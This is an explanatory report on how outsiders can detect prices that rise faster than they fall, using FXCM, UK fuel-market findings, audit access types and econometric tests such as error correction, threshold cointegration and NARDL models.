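# Detecting one-directional exploitation by automated systems from their outputs alone

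## What is one-directional exploitation, and what can an outsider observe?

One-directional exploitation is the repeated use of a system's discretion so that one party loses more from moves against it than it gains from moves in its favour, when neither costs nor a neutral rule fully explains the difference. The system might set fuel prices, drivers' pay or customers' bills, or give users advice. In the simplest case, a seller's cost rises by 10p and falls by 10p some weeks later, and a buyer who cannot see the seller's books asks whether the seller treated the rise and the fall alike.

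Suppose a litre of fuel costs the seller 100p and sells for 110p. When the cost rises to 110p, the seller raises the price to 120p the same day. When the cost drops back to 100p, the seller takes 2p off at the start of each week and gets back to 110p in the fifth. In the first four weeks the buyer pays 8p, 6p, 4p and 2p a litre more than after an immediate cut, so a driver who buys 40 litres a week loses £8. If the seller had also raised the price by 2p a week, the same driver would have saved £8 during the rise, and the two delays would have cancelled out. Slow price cuts therefore prove little by themselves, because the buyer's loss comes from prices falling more slowly than they rise.

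Economists use "pass-through" to mean the share of a cost change that appears in the price. In the example, pass-through reaches 100% for both rises and falls, and only the speed differs. The amount can also differ. A seller who adds the full 10p when the cost rises, but takes off only 7p when it falls by the same amount, has a pass-through of 100% for the rise and 70% for the fall. Either pattern is an asymmetric adjustment. The definition also requires discretion, which excludes a seller whose contract fixes every price at last Monday's cost plus 10p, because that seller can't choose when to change the price.

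Much of the worry about automated systems concerns optimizers, which adjust their outputs to raise some measured quantity, such as profit or engagement. An optimizer that controls when prices change may delay price cuts because doing so raises profit. A fixed rule can harm customers in the same way, and an unusually clear case involved a setting on a trading platform. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2014) describes how the currency broker FXCM handled orders between August 2006 and December 2010. A customer who saw euros at 1.29 dollars and chose "buy" waited a moment while the FXCM group placed a matching order with a bank. If the price had meanwhile risen to 1.30, the customer paid 1.30, received a new quote or did not get the trade, depending on the account's settings. If it had fallen to 1.28, the group bought at 1.28, charged the customer 1.29 and kept the difference.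 It kept about $9.8 million from customers of its main UK company, an average of roughly $3.70 per affected trade. Few people would notice a loss that small, but an observer of many such orders could have noticed that customers got the quoted price or a worse one and never a better one.

### High prices and unequal responses

A high price is a separate complaint. Take a seller who always charges cost plus a fixed markup *m* and reprices daily:

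price = cost + *m*, so change in price = change in cost.

The markup drops out of the second equation, so a test that compares rises with falls will pass this seller whether *m* is 3p or 30p, even though at 30p the buyer is harmed every day. A seller can also fail the test while charging low prices. For example, a discount station with a thin markup in quiet months can raise prices at once and cut them slowly, and still be the cheapest in town.

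British fuel retailing has supplied examples of both a change in level and a change in response. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reported the first in its *Supply of road fuel in the United Kingdom market study* (2023), which found that supermarkets' average fuel margin rose from 4.6p a litre in 2019 to 10.8p in 2022. It also found a change in response: in 2022 the supermarket chain Asda decided to cut prices at some of its stations more slowly than before as wholesale prices fell. The CMA estimated that the higher margins cost supermarket customers about £900 million in 2022, but that figure covers the whole rise in margins, not just the effect of the slower cuts. Motorway stations mainly show a difference in level. The CMA's *Enhanced monitoring report in response to the Middle East conflict* (2026), published in June, found that their petrol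 was around 25p a litre more expensive than the supermarkets' from mid-March to late May, and that the gap was broadly stable. An outsider cannot tell from a stable gap whether either group cuts prices more slowly than it raises them.

This work commonly uses two measures of a seller's profit, the spread and the margin. The spread is the retail price minus a public benchmark for wholesale cost, which anyone can calculate from published data. The margin is the retail price minus what the seller paid, which only the seller knows unless somebody compels disclosure. The CMA prefers margins as a guide to competition because they reflect the costs retailers actually incurred. But its margin figures come from monthly management accounts, so they don't show daily or weekly changes. A daily spread can therefore be more useful for measuring how fast a price responds, even though it is a cruder estimate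 of profit.

Both measures can mislead an auditor who looks at only one direction. Retailers buy fuel before they sell it, so the CMA's August 2026 *Enhanced monitoring report* compared pump prices with the wholesale benchmark of two weeks earlier. On that basis, petrol spreads in May and June 2026 mostly stayed below their pre-conflict level, while diesel spreads stayed above theirs until the end of June. One retailer's margin jumped by 4p a litre in June, when its costs fell before it began to adjust its prices. The same retailer's margin had dropped correspondingly in March, when wholesale prices rose. The CMA attributed both changes to a passive pricing policy and a short gap between buying fuel and selling it. Like the driver with the two £8 sums, the retailer was slow in both directions, with roughly even effects, but an auditor who saw only June could conclude that it was holding back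 a saving.

### Four claims an auditor may want to prove

An accusation of one-directional exploitation bundles together four claims, each harder to establish than the one before it:

1. Outcomes are asymmetric.
2. Costs and data faults do not explain the asymmetry.
3. The system's optimization causes it.
4. It counts as exploitation.

An outsider can measure whether outcomes are asymmetric, given enough rises and falls to compare. Ruling out costs and data faults as explanations requires information from outside the price record, such as when the seller bought its stock and whether the benchmark is close to what it paid. Sellers may also have their own reasons for changing prices quickly in one direction, as when British retailers raised prices in March 2026 partly to protect shrinking stocks.

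Optimization causes the asymmetry if the asymmetry would shrink or vanish when the system pursued a different objective under the same conditions. This can happen without anyone wanting the result. For example, pricing software whose only target is weekly profit might try fast and slow price cuts, lose few customers with the slow ones, and settle on them. No employee instructed it to cut prices slowly, and perhaps none knows that it does. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, consider explicitly coded misconduct in platform algorithms improbable and say that harmful behaviour more often emerges when the algorithm is in use.

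A case from social media has the same structure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) recounts that around 2017 one of the objectives in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The change amplified emotional content, and the company's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. The objective caused the harm as an unintended side effect. Intent can still matter for blame, and Cen and Alur point out that much of US law considers it when assigning culpability, but a system's outputs do not reveal what people intended.

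The claim that an asymmetry counts as exploitation needs a standard of fair treatment as well as data. Cen and Alur make the dependence explicit in their formal account of an audit. They write the requirement as a function *g* and call an algorithm *f* compliant when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For the fuel buyer, *g* might be

*g*(*f*) = (losses from adverse moves − gains from favourable moves − the part that costs explain) − tolerance.

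Statistical methods can estimate the bracket, but people have to choose the tolerance and decide whether the seller owed the buyer the favourable moves.

Equally lopsided records can support different verdicts depending on that last decision, as the FXCM case shows. A limit order instructs a broker to trade once a set price becomes available. FXCM treated such orders as agreements to trade at exactly that price, but the European directive then in force defined them as orders to trade at that price "or better". The group kept about $3.1 million from price improvements on limit orders, and the customers' claim to the money depended largely on those two words. A complete trade log would have looked the same under either reading. The FCA judged the conduct against its rules on best execution and its principle that firms must treat customers fairly, and called the handling of price movements "inherently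 unfair". In its fuel reports, the CMA instead treats slow price cuts as a symptom of weak competition, not as a breach of a duty to the driver.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor see

How well an auditor can check these claims depends on access. Cen and Alur distinguish four types: access to the training data, to the training procedure (including the objective that the developer optimized), to the model "skeleton" (the architecture and the connections between components, without the learned parameters), and to the trained model itself. The weakest form of access to a trained model is black-box access, also known as query access, in which the auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. The strongest forms add the model's weights. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and the strongest forms to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

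Cen and Alur recommend query access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because models built with the same training data or the same procedures can behave differently. Only evidence from the trained model is unambiguously about the system in use. Many outsiders have to start with less than query access, and some regulators can demand quite different material, so the range of access that matters for one-directional exploitation is wider than Cen and Alur's list.

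| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can vary | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Posted prices and public cost benchmarks | Nothing | The seller's own costs; offers to individuals |
| Pooled user records | Prices, pay or bills that many users received | Only whom to recruit | Users who did not take part; most of the system's inputs |
| Query access | The output for each chosen input | Any input the interface accepts | The objective; anyone's intent |
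| Company records | Costs, stock, margins, internal documents | Nothing | What the system would have done in other conditions |
| Model internals | Weights, code, training objective | Inputs and, with permission, the system itself | The seller's costs, unless records come too |

Public outputs can be prompt and cover almost an entire market. Since February 2026 the UK's Fuel Finder scheme has required petrol stations to report each price change within 30 minutes, and the CMA estimates that registered stations sell 99% of the country's road fuel, but the database contains no invoices. Pooled records help when each person's loss is tiny or each person sees a different price, as with FXCM's customers. Harpenau and colleagues describe audits in which recruits install a browser extension that collects what a platform shows them. They warn that these volunteers may be unrepresentative, including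 in ways the auditor never observes.

Query access allows a different kind of inference, because the auditor can change one input and hold the others fixed. In a review of content moderation audits, Harpenau and colleagues found that studies which counted the illegal posts on a platform could not establish why the posts had survived, while studies that submitted items with known features could tie the results to those features. For the 10p question, an auditor would ideally give the pricing system a 10p cost increase and a 10p cost decrease from the same starting point and compare the responses. Few outsiders can do this, because only the seller controls the channel that supplies the wholesale cost. An auditor with fake customer accounts can vary the customer's location, device or purchase history, but not that cost. Even an auditor who can change the cost input must also check that the version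 under test is the one that sets real prices.

Company records can reveal decisions that outputs alone cannot. The CMA used its statutory information-gathering powers to learn that Asda had decided to slow its price cuts, and no amount of pump-price data would have shown that decision. Model internals offer the most direct evidence of cause because they include the training objective, but Harpenau and colleagues caution that real code is so long and complex that reading it seldom tells an auditor what the system will do. Access to the evidence in one row of the table also doesn't guarantee access to the evidence in the rows above it. For example, a laboratory that has all of a pricing model's weights but none of the seller's invoices cannot calculate the seller's margin.

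### Why economists met the problem first

Long before anyone audited software, economists had most of what they needed to study whether petrol prices rise faster than they fall. Stations post their prices on large signs, the product is nearly uniform, and one input with a published price, crude oil, accounts for a large majority of the movement in pump prices. Public suspicion gave them a reason to look. *Rockets & Feathers*, a paper from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, traces the question through three inquiries by Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission, which reported in 1965, 1979 and 1990. The title refers to prices that rise quickly when costs rise and fall slowly when costs fall. Regulators still use the phrase. In March 2026 the CMA said it would look for "rocket and feather" pricing as wholesale costs changed.

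The 1990 inquiry found no evidence that the average delay differed between cost increases and cost decreases, but the two patterns looked different. After an increase, prices held steady for a while and then moved rapidly. After a decrease, they started to move sooner, but in a series of smaller steps. If "average delay" means the average wait for each penny of the change, and the whole change eventually reaches the pump, then equal delays leave a driver who buys steadily no worse off over the two moves, even if the price curves look different. An asymmetric pattern can therefore occur without a one-directional loss, and telling whether there is a loss takes more than looking at the curves. The commission had relied on charts and descriptive analysis of weekly company data for 1987 to 1989. It had not used regression, which economists applied next.

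## How do economists test whether prices rise faster than they fall?

Economists usually run a regression that measures separately how prices respond to cost increases and to cost decreases, then check whether chance could explain the difference. Robert Bacon's *Rockets & Feathers* applied an early version of this test to British petrol in 1990, in reply to the commission's charts, and was published as a journal article the following year. The UK Department of Energy had given evidence to the inquiry but had not found a rigorous way to test for asymmetry.

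### Bacon's partial adjustment model

Bacon began with a target price, the level at which the pump price would settle if costs stopped changing. He built it from the Rotterdam wholesale price of petrol, converted into sterling, plus a constant and a slow upward trend for other costs. He preferred the wholesale price to the price of crude oil because a refinery makes several products at once. When demand for heavy fuel oil falls, as it did in the 1980s, petrol can become more expensive relative to crude oil without any change in how retailers behave.

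In a partial adjustment model, the price closes a fixed share of the gap to its target in each period:

change in price = β × gap, where gap = target − last period's price.

If β is 0.3 and the target jumps by 10p, the price rises by 3p in the first period, then by 30% of the remaining 7p, and so on. A 10p drop in the target produces the same path upside down, so this model cannot represent rockets and feathers. Bacon therefore added a squared term:

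change in price = β × gap + α × gap².

The squared gap is positive whether the gap itself is positive or negative, so a positive α makes every price rise larger and every price cut smaller. If α is zero, the model is symmetric, so the test for asymmetry is whether α differs from zero. From 180 fortnightly observations between 1982 and 1990, Bacon estimated β at 0.281 and α at 0.0265. The t-ratio on α was 2.07, just above the usual cut-off of about 2. With these estimates, a 2p gap produces a first step of 0.67p upwards or 0.46p downwards.

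Bacon explained that it is hard to split the data into periods of rising and falling costs, though this would have been simpler, because the latest cost change doesn't show which way the price should be moving. After a large cost cut, the price may need to fall for several fortnights, even if the cost rises slightly in the meantime. To sort the periods correctly, an analyst would already have to know the lags that the model has to estimate.

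Bacon summarized each path by its mean lag, the average delay before each penny of a cost change reached the price. For a 1p change, the mean lag was 4.38 fortnights after a cost rise and 4.77 after a fall, a difference of about five and a half days.

A drawback of the squared term is that it fixes the form of the asymmetry in advance. Borenstein, Cameron and Gilbert (1997), in *Do Gasoline Prices Respond Asymmetrically to Crude Oil Price Changes?*, objected that it makes the asymmetry proportionally larger as the gap grows. With Bacon's own estimates, the equation predicts that a price 10p above its target will fall by only 0.16p in the first fortnight, and that a price 11p above will rise. Borenstein and colleagues also objected to the underlying partial adjustment model, which closes the same proportion of the gap in every period and so does not fit a seller who waits two weeks and then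 makes the whole change at once.

### Unit roots and cointegration

A more flexible model has to allow for the way fuel prices wander. A series has a unit root if every shock has a permanent effect on its level. An example is the running total of a gambler who wins or loses a pound on each toss of a coin, because nothing pulls the total back towards zero. Two such series can drift in the same direction for years by accident, and a regression of one on the other may then show a strong relationship, with large t-ratios, where none exists.

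Analysts can avoid this problem by using changes instead of levels, because one coin toss is unrelated to the next. But a regression on changes alone doesn't capture whether the buyer eventually gets the full benefit of a cost cut. It can show that the price fell by 3p in the week after a 10p cost cut, but it has no term that would bring the price down by the other 7p after the few lags it includes.

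Cointegration solves the problem when two series have unit roots but some combination of them does not wander. Suppose petrol sells for 10p more than its wholesale cost in the long run. The price and the cost can each end up anywhere, but the difference between them keeps returning to 10p. When the difference is 13p, an analyst can expect the price to fall relative to cost and include that expectation in the regression.

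The augmented Dickey–Fuller test checks whether a high level in one period predicts a fall in the next, as it would if something pulled the series back. To test for cointegration, an analyst regresses price on cost and applies the same check to the residuals.

The results can leave room for judgement. In US data for 1986 to 1992, Borenstein and colleagues could reject a unit root at the 5% level in the price of crude oil but not in the retail price of petrol. They called the evidence mixed and assumed unit roots throughout, because the estimated pull was close to zero in every series. The evidence was clear that retail petrol and crude oil prices were cointegrated, with a test statistic of −4.53 against a critical value of −3.84. For crude oil and the wholesale price at city terminals, they could reject the absence of cointegration only at the 15% level, but they still treated the pair as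 cointegrated.

### The asymmetric error correction model

An error correction model combines both kinds of information: price responds to recent cost changes and also drifts back towards its long-run relation with cost. To make the model asymmetric, Borenstein and colleagues split each cost change into two variables. If the cost rises by 4p, Δ*c*⁺ is 4 and Δ*c*⁻ is 0. If it falls by 4p, Δ*c*⁺ is 0 and Δ*c*⁻ is −4. Without its time trend and seasonal terms, their equation is:

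Δ*p*ₜ = Σ(β⁺ᵢ Δ*c*⁺ₜ₋ᵢ + β⁻ᵢ Δ*c*⁻ₜ₋ᵢ) + Σ(γ⁺ᵢ Δ*p*⁺ₜ₋ᵢ + γ⁻ᵢ Δ*p*⁻ₜ₋ᵢ) − λ(*p*ₜ₋₁ − *a* − *b* *c*ₜ₋₁) + εₜ

Here *p* is the price, *c* is the cost, Δ means the change since the previous period, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The other symbols do the following work:

- β⁺ᵢ and β⁻ᵢ are the shares of a cost increase and a cost decrease that reach the price directly after *i* periods.
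- γ⁺ᵢ and γ⁻ᵢ capture momentum, the effect of earlier price rises and cuts on the current price change.
- *a* + *b* *c* is the long-run price for a given cost, so *b* is the long-run pass-through.
- λ is the share of the gap between the actual and long-run price that closes each period.

Because each lag has its own coefficient, the price can stay flat for two weeks and then jump, or keep rising for a while after the cost has started to fall. Borenstein and colleagues added lags until another one no longer improved the fit significantly, then checked that the errors showed no pattern over time.

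They also considered whether the cost benchmark was independent of pump prices. A surge in local demand can raise both when fresh supplies take time to arrive, which would look like pass-through in an ordinary regression. They therefore used two-stage least squares, which uses only the part of a cost change that outside variables can predict. Their outside variables were two crude oil prices in England and the price of oil for delivery six months ahead, which a brief surge in American demand should barely affect. Ordinary regression gave very similar results.

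### From coefficients to a buyer's loss

A stripped-down version of the equation shows how coefficients turn into money. Suppose the long-run price is cost plus 10p, a quarter of any gap closes each week, and the first-week response is 0.7 of a cost rise but only 0.3 of a cost fall:

Δ*p*ₜ = 0.7 Δ*c*⁺ₜ + 0.3 Δ*c*⁻ₜ − 0.25(*p*ₜ₋₁ − 10 − *c*ₜ₋₁)

The cost starts at 100p and the price at 110p. The cost then rises to 110p, which makes the long-run price 120p. Once the price has settled there, the cost falls back to 100p.

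| Week after the cost change | Price after the rise | Amount below 120p | Price after the fall | Amount above 110p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.00p | 3.00p | 117.00p | 7.00p |
| 2 | 117.75p | 2.25p | 115.25p | 5.25p |
| 3 | 118.31p | 1.69p | 113.94p | 3.94p |
| 4 | 118.73p | 1.27p | 112.95p | 2.95p |
| Total over all weeks | | 12p | | 28p |

After the rise, someone who buys a litre a week saves a total of 12p compared with paying the long-run price. After the fall, the same buyer overpays by 28p. The buyer loses 16p overall, even though the cost has returned to its starting level.

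If the first-week response is instead 0.3 in both directions, the buyer saves 28p after the rise and overpays by 28p after the fall, so the two cancel, as the driver's two £8 sums did. Someone who saw only the fall could not tell this market from the previous one.

The loss also depends on how quickly the gap closes. In this example, a quarter of the gap closes each week, so the loss is 10p × (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ 0.25 = 16p. If half the gap closed each week, the same first-week responses would cost the buyer only 8p. A small difference between the two coefficients can therefore cost buyers more than a large one if the gap closes slowly enough.

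Hand calculation becomes tedious with more lags and momentum terms, so economists compute a cumulative response function, which gives the total change in price *h* weeks after a one-off 1p change in cost. They build it week by week, adding the direct effect of the cost change, the momentum from earlier price changes, and the pull back to the long-run level. In the example, the response approaches 1 in both cases, running 0.70, 0.78, 0.83, 0.87 after a rise and 0.30, 0.48, 0.61, 0.70 after a fall.

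Borenstein and colleagues argued that the gap between the two curves at any single date is a poor measure of consumers' total loss, so they measured the area between the curves. Here that area is 1.6, so consumers lose 1.6p for every 1p that the cost rises and falls back, or 16p for a 10p change.

When the whole cost change eventually reaches the pump, the area also equals the difference between Bacon's mean lags. In the example, each penny takes an average of 1.2 weeks to arrive after a rise and 2.8 weeks after a fall, again a difference of 1.6 weeks. By the same arithmetic, Bacon's own estimates imply that someone who buys a litre a week loses about 0.8p when the cost rises by 1p and then falls back. The area is useful because it converts directly into a sum of money. It also shows, as Borenstein and colleagues point out, that buyers in an asymmetric market lose money when costs fluctuate,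 even if costs have no upward trend.

### Testing whether chance explains the difference

Estimated coefficients are never exactly equal, so the analyst needs a test. The strictest version of symmetry requires β⁺ᵢ to equal β⁻ᵢ at every lag. The analyst estimates the model with and without this restriction and uses an F test or a Wald test to judge whether the restriction worsens the fit by more than chance would explain. A looser version requires only that the β⁺ coefficients have the same sum as the β⁻ coefficients. *Modelling Asymmetric Cointegration and Dynamic Multipliers in a Nonlinear ARDL Framework* (Shin, Yu and Greenwood-Nimmo, 2011) includes both versions.

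The choice matters a great deal to an auditor because the strict test can reject symmetry even when the buyer has lost nothing overall. A seller might again raise the price by 7p in the first week after a 10p cost increase but, after a 10p decrease, do nothing for a week and then cut by 7p on top of the usual quarter of the gap. Given enough data, the strict test would reject symmetry for this seller. Yet the buyer saves 12p after the rise and overpays by the same total after the fall: 10p in the first week, 0.5p in the second and steadily less after that.

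This happens because, when the model has no momentum terms and the same λ and *b* apply in both directions, the loss depends only on the two sums:

buyer's net loss = size of cost change × (sum of β⁺ − sum of β⁻) ÷ λ

The looser test is therefore the relevant one for one-directional exploitation. The strict test can detect a harmless difference in timing, like the pattern the British commission described in 1990. If momentum differs between price rises and price cuts, the formula no longer holds, and the analyst should test the area between the curves directly.

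Testing the area requires a confidence band, because the curves depend in complicated ways on many uncertain coefficients. Borenstein and colleagues used the delta method, which approximates how much the curve would move if each coefficient moved within its margin of error. They checked the result with a bootstrap, which gave similar bands. The bootstrap reuses the model's unexplained errors to generate many artificial price histories, re-estimates the model on each, and records how much the curves vary.

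The bands widen as the weeks pass, because errors in the coefficients accumulate. A chart that draws a separate band around each curve is also easy to misread, because the two bands can overlap even when the difference between the curves is statistically significant. Shin and colleagues instead bootstrap the difference, so a reader can look for the weeks in which its band excludes zero.

A test can also fail to reject symmetry because there are too few data. Galeotti, Lanza and Manera (2001), in *Rockets and Feathers Revisited*, warn that the usual F tests tend to miss asymmetry in small samples, and they bootstrapped the tests for this reason. In simulations by Shin and colleagues where the first-period responses to rises and falls differed by 0.5, the test for a short-run difference had only moderate power with 100 observations but detected the difference almost every time with 400. With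 weekly prices, 100 observations cover about two years and 400 cover nearly eight. Real markets may be noisier than the simulations, so an auditor should run a similar simulation with realistic numbers before treating a null result as reassurance.

Rejecting the hypothesis of symmetry supports the claim that outcomes are asymmetric but does little to explain why. Borenstein and colleagues stress that their result implies neither market power nor unusual profits.

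### Threshold cointegration

The 1997 model uses the same long-run pass-through, *b*, and the same speed at which gaps close, λ, in both directions. Later methods let one or the other differ by direction.

| Method | What can differ by direction | What stays the same | Suspicion it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric error correction model | Responses to recent cost changes (β) and momentum (γ) | λ and *b* | The seller reacts quickly to cost rises and delays after cost cuts |
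| Threshold cointegration | The speed at which gaps close (λ) | *b* | High margins last longer than low ones, whatever caused them |
| Nonlinear distributed lag model | β and *b* | λ | Part of each cost cut never reaches the buyer |

To see why λ might matter, suppose a seller passes on 0.3 of every cost change in the first week, up or down, then closes 35% of the remaining gap each week when the price is too low but only 20% when it is too high. Someone who buys a litre a week saves 20p in total after a 10p cost rise but loses 35p after a 10p fall, a net loss of 15p. A model with a single λ has no coefficient for this difference, though extra lags might pick up some of it. Galeotti and colleagues therefore estimated separate speeds of return for prices that were too high and too low, as well as separate responses to cost rises and falls.

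Enders and Siklos (1998), in *Cointegration and Threshold Adjustment*, developed a test built around the same idea. The analyst first regresses price on cost and saves the gap *u*, which is positive when the price is higher than its long-run level. The next step is to estimate how the gap changes, with a different speed on each side of a threshold τ:

Δ*u*ₜ = −λ₁ *u*ₜ₋₁ + error, if *u*ₜ₋₁ is at or above τ

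Δ*u*ₜ = −λ₂ *u*ₜ₋₁ + error, if *u*ₜ₋₁ is below τ

The regression usually also includes lagged changes in the gap. The analyst first tests whether λ₁ and λ₂ are both zero, which would mean that gaps never close and that price and cost are not cointegrated. This test needs its own table of critical values. Testing whether λ₁ equals λ₂ makes sense only if the first test rejects the hypothesis that both are zero. If they are equal, the model reduces to ordinary linear cointegration, which Schweikert (2018) describes as a special case. Rockets and feathers would appear as a λ₂ larger than λ₁, because low prices would rise faster than high prices would fall.

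In another version, called the "momentum" version, the speed of adjustment depends on whether the gap has just grown or shrunk. It compares the latest change in the gap, rather than its level, with the threshold (Osinska and Galecki, 2022). This would suit a seller who quickly reverses any fall in the margin but lets increases persist.

The analyst can set the threshold τ at zero or estimate it from the data. The software company Estima offers a procedure that tries the observed values, except the most extreme, and keeps the one that gives the smallest squared errors. A nonzero threshold can make economic sense, since a station may not change its price over half a penny. But the search tends to pick splits that make the two sides look different, so the test for equal speeds has to allow for this.

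Some studies use more than one threshold. *Asymmetries, Outliers and Structural Stability in the US Gasoline Market* (Bagnai and Mongeau Ospina) describes a 2010 model by Douglas with four regimes, from very low to very high margins. The two middle regimes held about 86% of the observations. An auditor can use such a model to check whether an asymmetry is part of everyday pricing or appears only when margins are extreme.

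The Enders–Siklos test alone would miss the 16p loss in the earlier example. That seller closes 25% of every gap, whether the price is too high or too low, and the asymmetry lies entirely in the first week's reaction. The test compares only how fast gaps shrink, not how large they are when they open, so it would tend to find equal speeds. An auditor with good cost data should therefore also estimate the responses to cost changes. The Enders–Siklos test is more useful on its own for studying how long high margins last, including margins that widened for reasons other than a change in the cost benchmark.

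### The nonlinear distributed lag model

Threshold models still assume one long-run relationship between price and cost. But a seller might eventually pass on all of a 10p cost rise and only 7p of an equal fall. Bagnai and Mongeau-Ospina warn in *Long- and Short-Run Price Asymmetries and Hysteresis in the Italian Gasoline Market* that if the long-run response differs by direction in this way, assuming a single relationship can bias the short-run estimates as well as the long-run ones.

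The nonlinear autoregressive distributed lag model of Shin and colleagues, or NARDL, can represent this seller. It replaces the cost with two running totals. One, *c*⁺, adds up every cost increase since the start of the record, and the other, *c*⁻, adds up every decrease. If the cost goes from 100p to 110p, back to 100p and up to 110p again, *c*⁺ is 20 and *c*⁻ is −10. The pull towards the long run then becomes:

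−λ(*p*ₜ₋₁ − *a* − *b*⁺ *c*⁺ₜ₋₁ − *b*⁻ *c*⁻ₜ₋₁)

The rest of the equation matches the 1997 model, except that momentum is the same for price rises and cuts. If *b*⁺ equals *b*⁻, the two running totals combine into the cost itself, and the long-run part becomes the same as in the 1997 model. An auditor can therefore start with the wider model, test whether *b*⁺ equals *b*⁻, and simplify the model if the data are consistent with equality. The model also produces cumulative response curves, which level off at *b*⁺ and *b*⁻.

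Claiming that *b*⁺ and *b*⁻ differ is a much stronger accusation than claiming a difference in speed. For the seller who returns only 7p of each 10p, *b*⁺ is 1 and *b*⁻ is 0.7. After the cost rises by 10p and falls back, the price stays 3p higher. Someone who buys a litre a week pays 3p more each week, or £1.56 a year, for as long as the gap lasts. Ten such rises and falls would leave the price 30p higher with the cost unchanged. Few markets could sustain that for long, so an estimate that implies it is suspect.

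*Two-Step Nonlinear ARDL Estimation* (Cho, Greenwood-Nimmo and Shin, 2026) shows that both running totals mostly follow a time trend, because one can only grow and the other can only shrink. If wages or rents rise steadily and the model omits them, the totals can absorb that trend, and ordinary inflation in those costs may look like a refusal to pass on cost cuts. Bacon's separate trend for other costs guards against this.

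NARDL has a practical advantage when the evidence on unit roots is mixed, as it was for Borenstein and colleagues. Shin and colleagues check that price and cost have a long-run relationship using a "bounds test" with two critical values, one for variables that all have unit roots and one for variables that have none. A statistic beyond both values supports a long-run relationship in either case, while one between them is inconclusive. It is unclear whether the two running totals should count as one variable or two when choosing the critical values. Counting them as one is more cautious because it sets a higher bar.

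The original method estimates the whole equation in a single regression, and its tests have weak theoretical foundations. The two totals follow almost the same trend in opposite directions, so it is hard for a regression to separate them, even with a larger sample. Cho and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the original model, therefore split the estimation into two steps. With a single cost variable, they first regress price on *c*⁺ and the cost itself, so that the coefficient on *c*⁺ is *b*⁺ − *b*⁻, the long-run asymmetry an auditor wants to test. This step uses a "fully modified" regression, which corrects for errors that persist over time or move together with cost. They then put the resulting gap into an ordinary regression to estimate the short-run responses. Standard tests are valid at both steps, so an auditor who expects to defend a long-run asymmetry before a regulator or a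 court has good reason to use this version.

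## What have the tests found in fuel and grocery markets?

Most studies of petrol find that pump prices rise faster than they fall, and the clearest evidence comes from the last stage of the supply chain, between the wholesale terminal and the pump. However, two teams using daily prices from the same official German database reached opposite conclusions. Economists have also found asymmetry in grocery prices, but they have more trouble linking it to what shops paid for their goods.

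### American petrol, stage by stage

Refiners sell petrol in bulk on a "spot" market, terminals near cities sell it by the tanker load at what Americans call the "rack" price, and stations sell it to drivers. Because each stage has its own price, economists can test the stages separately and see which ones are slow to pass on cost cuts.

Borenstein and colleagues did this for January 1986 to December 1992, using the average pump price before tax in 33 US cities east of the Rocky Mountains. The working paper behind their article, Borenstein, Cameron and Gilbert's *Do Gasoline Prices Respond Asymmetrically to Crude Oil Changes?* (1992), reported that nearly all of a rise in the crude oil price reached the pump within four weeks, while a fall took eight.

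The asymmetry appeared at two of the three stages between crude oil and the pump. When the price of crude changed, the spot price of petrol rose faster than it fell, though it moved quickly in both directions. Terminal prices followed spot prices about equally fast in both directions. Pump prices responded faster to increases in terminal prices than to decreases. In the working paper, Borenstein and colleagues called this last asymmetry the most significant and argued that it probably reflected short-run market power among retailers, but by 1997 they wrote only that it possibly did.

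The survey firm collected pump prices twice a month but visited all but one of the cities only once a month, so successive averages came from two alternating groups of cities. The authors corrected for any fixed difference between the groups and found none that was statistically significant. Even so, data this coarse can't show what a station does in the first few days after its costs change.

In *New Evidence on Asymmetric Gasoline Price Responses*, Bachmeier and Griffin (2002) used daily prices from February 1985 to November 1998 to re-examine the first stage, from crude oil to the spot price. The responses to a $1 rise and a $1 fall in crude oil differed by less than 5 cents, and the test did not reject symmetry (*p* = 0.65).

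To find out why their answer differed from that of Borenstein and colleagues, Bachmeier and Griffin went back to the earlier study's period and changed one thing at a time. Borenstein and colleagues had estimated the long-run relation and the short-run responses in one step, whereas Bachmeier and Griffin preferred the standard method, which estimates the long-run relation first.

| Data | Estimation | Largest gap between responses to a $1 rise and a $1 fall | Symmetry rejected? |
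|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, 1986–1992 | One step | About 75 cents | Yes |
| Weekly, 1986–1992 | Two steps | About 30 cents | No |
| Daily, 1986–1992 | One step | 36 cents | No |
| Daily, 1985–1998 | Two steps | Under 5 cents | No |

Either change alone removed most of the evidence. The symmetric models also forecast petrol prices from 1992 to 1998 slightly better than the asymmetric ones, which would be odd if the asymmetry were large and lasting. The third row is weaker evidence of symmetry than it looks, because a sizeable asymmetry could have gone unnoticed. On the day with the largest gap, the margin of error was about 30 cents for the response to a rise and 50 cents for the response to a fall. The longer daily series is stronger evidence of symmetry.

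Bachmeier and Griffin did not test pump prices. They wrote that the earlier conclusions about retail prices might well be correct, but urged caution until daily data were available.

In *Asymmetric Pass-Through in U.S. Gasoline Prices* (2010), Matthew Chesnes, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, applied the standard two-step method to daily spot, rack and pump prices for 27 metropolitan areas from 2002 to 2009. Like Bachmeier and Griffin, he found no faster response of spot prices to increases in crude prices than to decreases. But when rack prices changed, pump prices rose on average more than four times as fast as they fell. The difference between the two responses was no longer statistically significant after seven to ten days.

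The asymmetry varied a lot between cities. The share of a rack price rise that reached the pump at once exceeded the share of a fall by 0.38 on the Minnesota side of Minneapolis–St Paul, but by only 0.08 on the Wisconsin side. Chesnes also found a larger asymmetry when he measured costs by the rack price of branded petrol, which carries a refiner's name and additives, than when he used the price of unbranded petrol.

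Chesnes estimated what the asymmetry cost drivers by comparing the average pump price after a cost cut with what it would have been if prices had fallen as fast as they rose. The difference was almost 5 cents a gallon in the worst area, the Indiana side of Louisville. Nationally it peaked in 2005, a year of severe hurricanes, and had shrunk to about 2 cents by 2009 for branded petrol. In a later version with data for 2000 to 2013, Chesnes estimated that prices rose three to four times as fast as they fell, and that this cost drivers 3.35 cents a gallon in 2013, around 1% of the price. A driver buying ten gallons a week would have paid about $17 extra that year.

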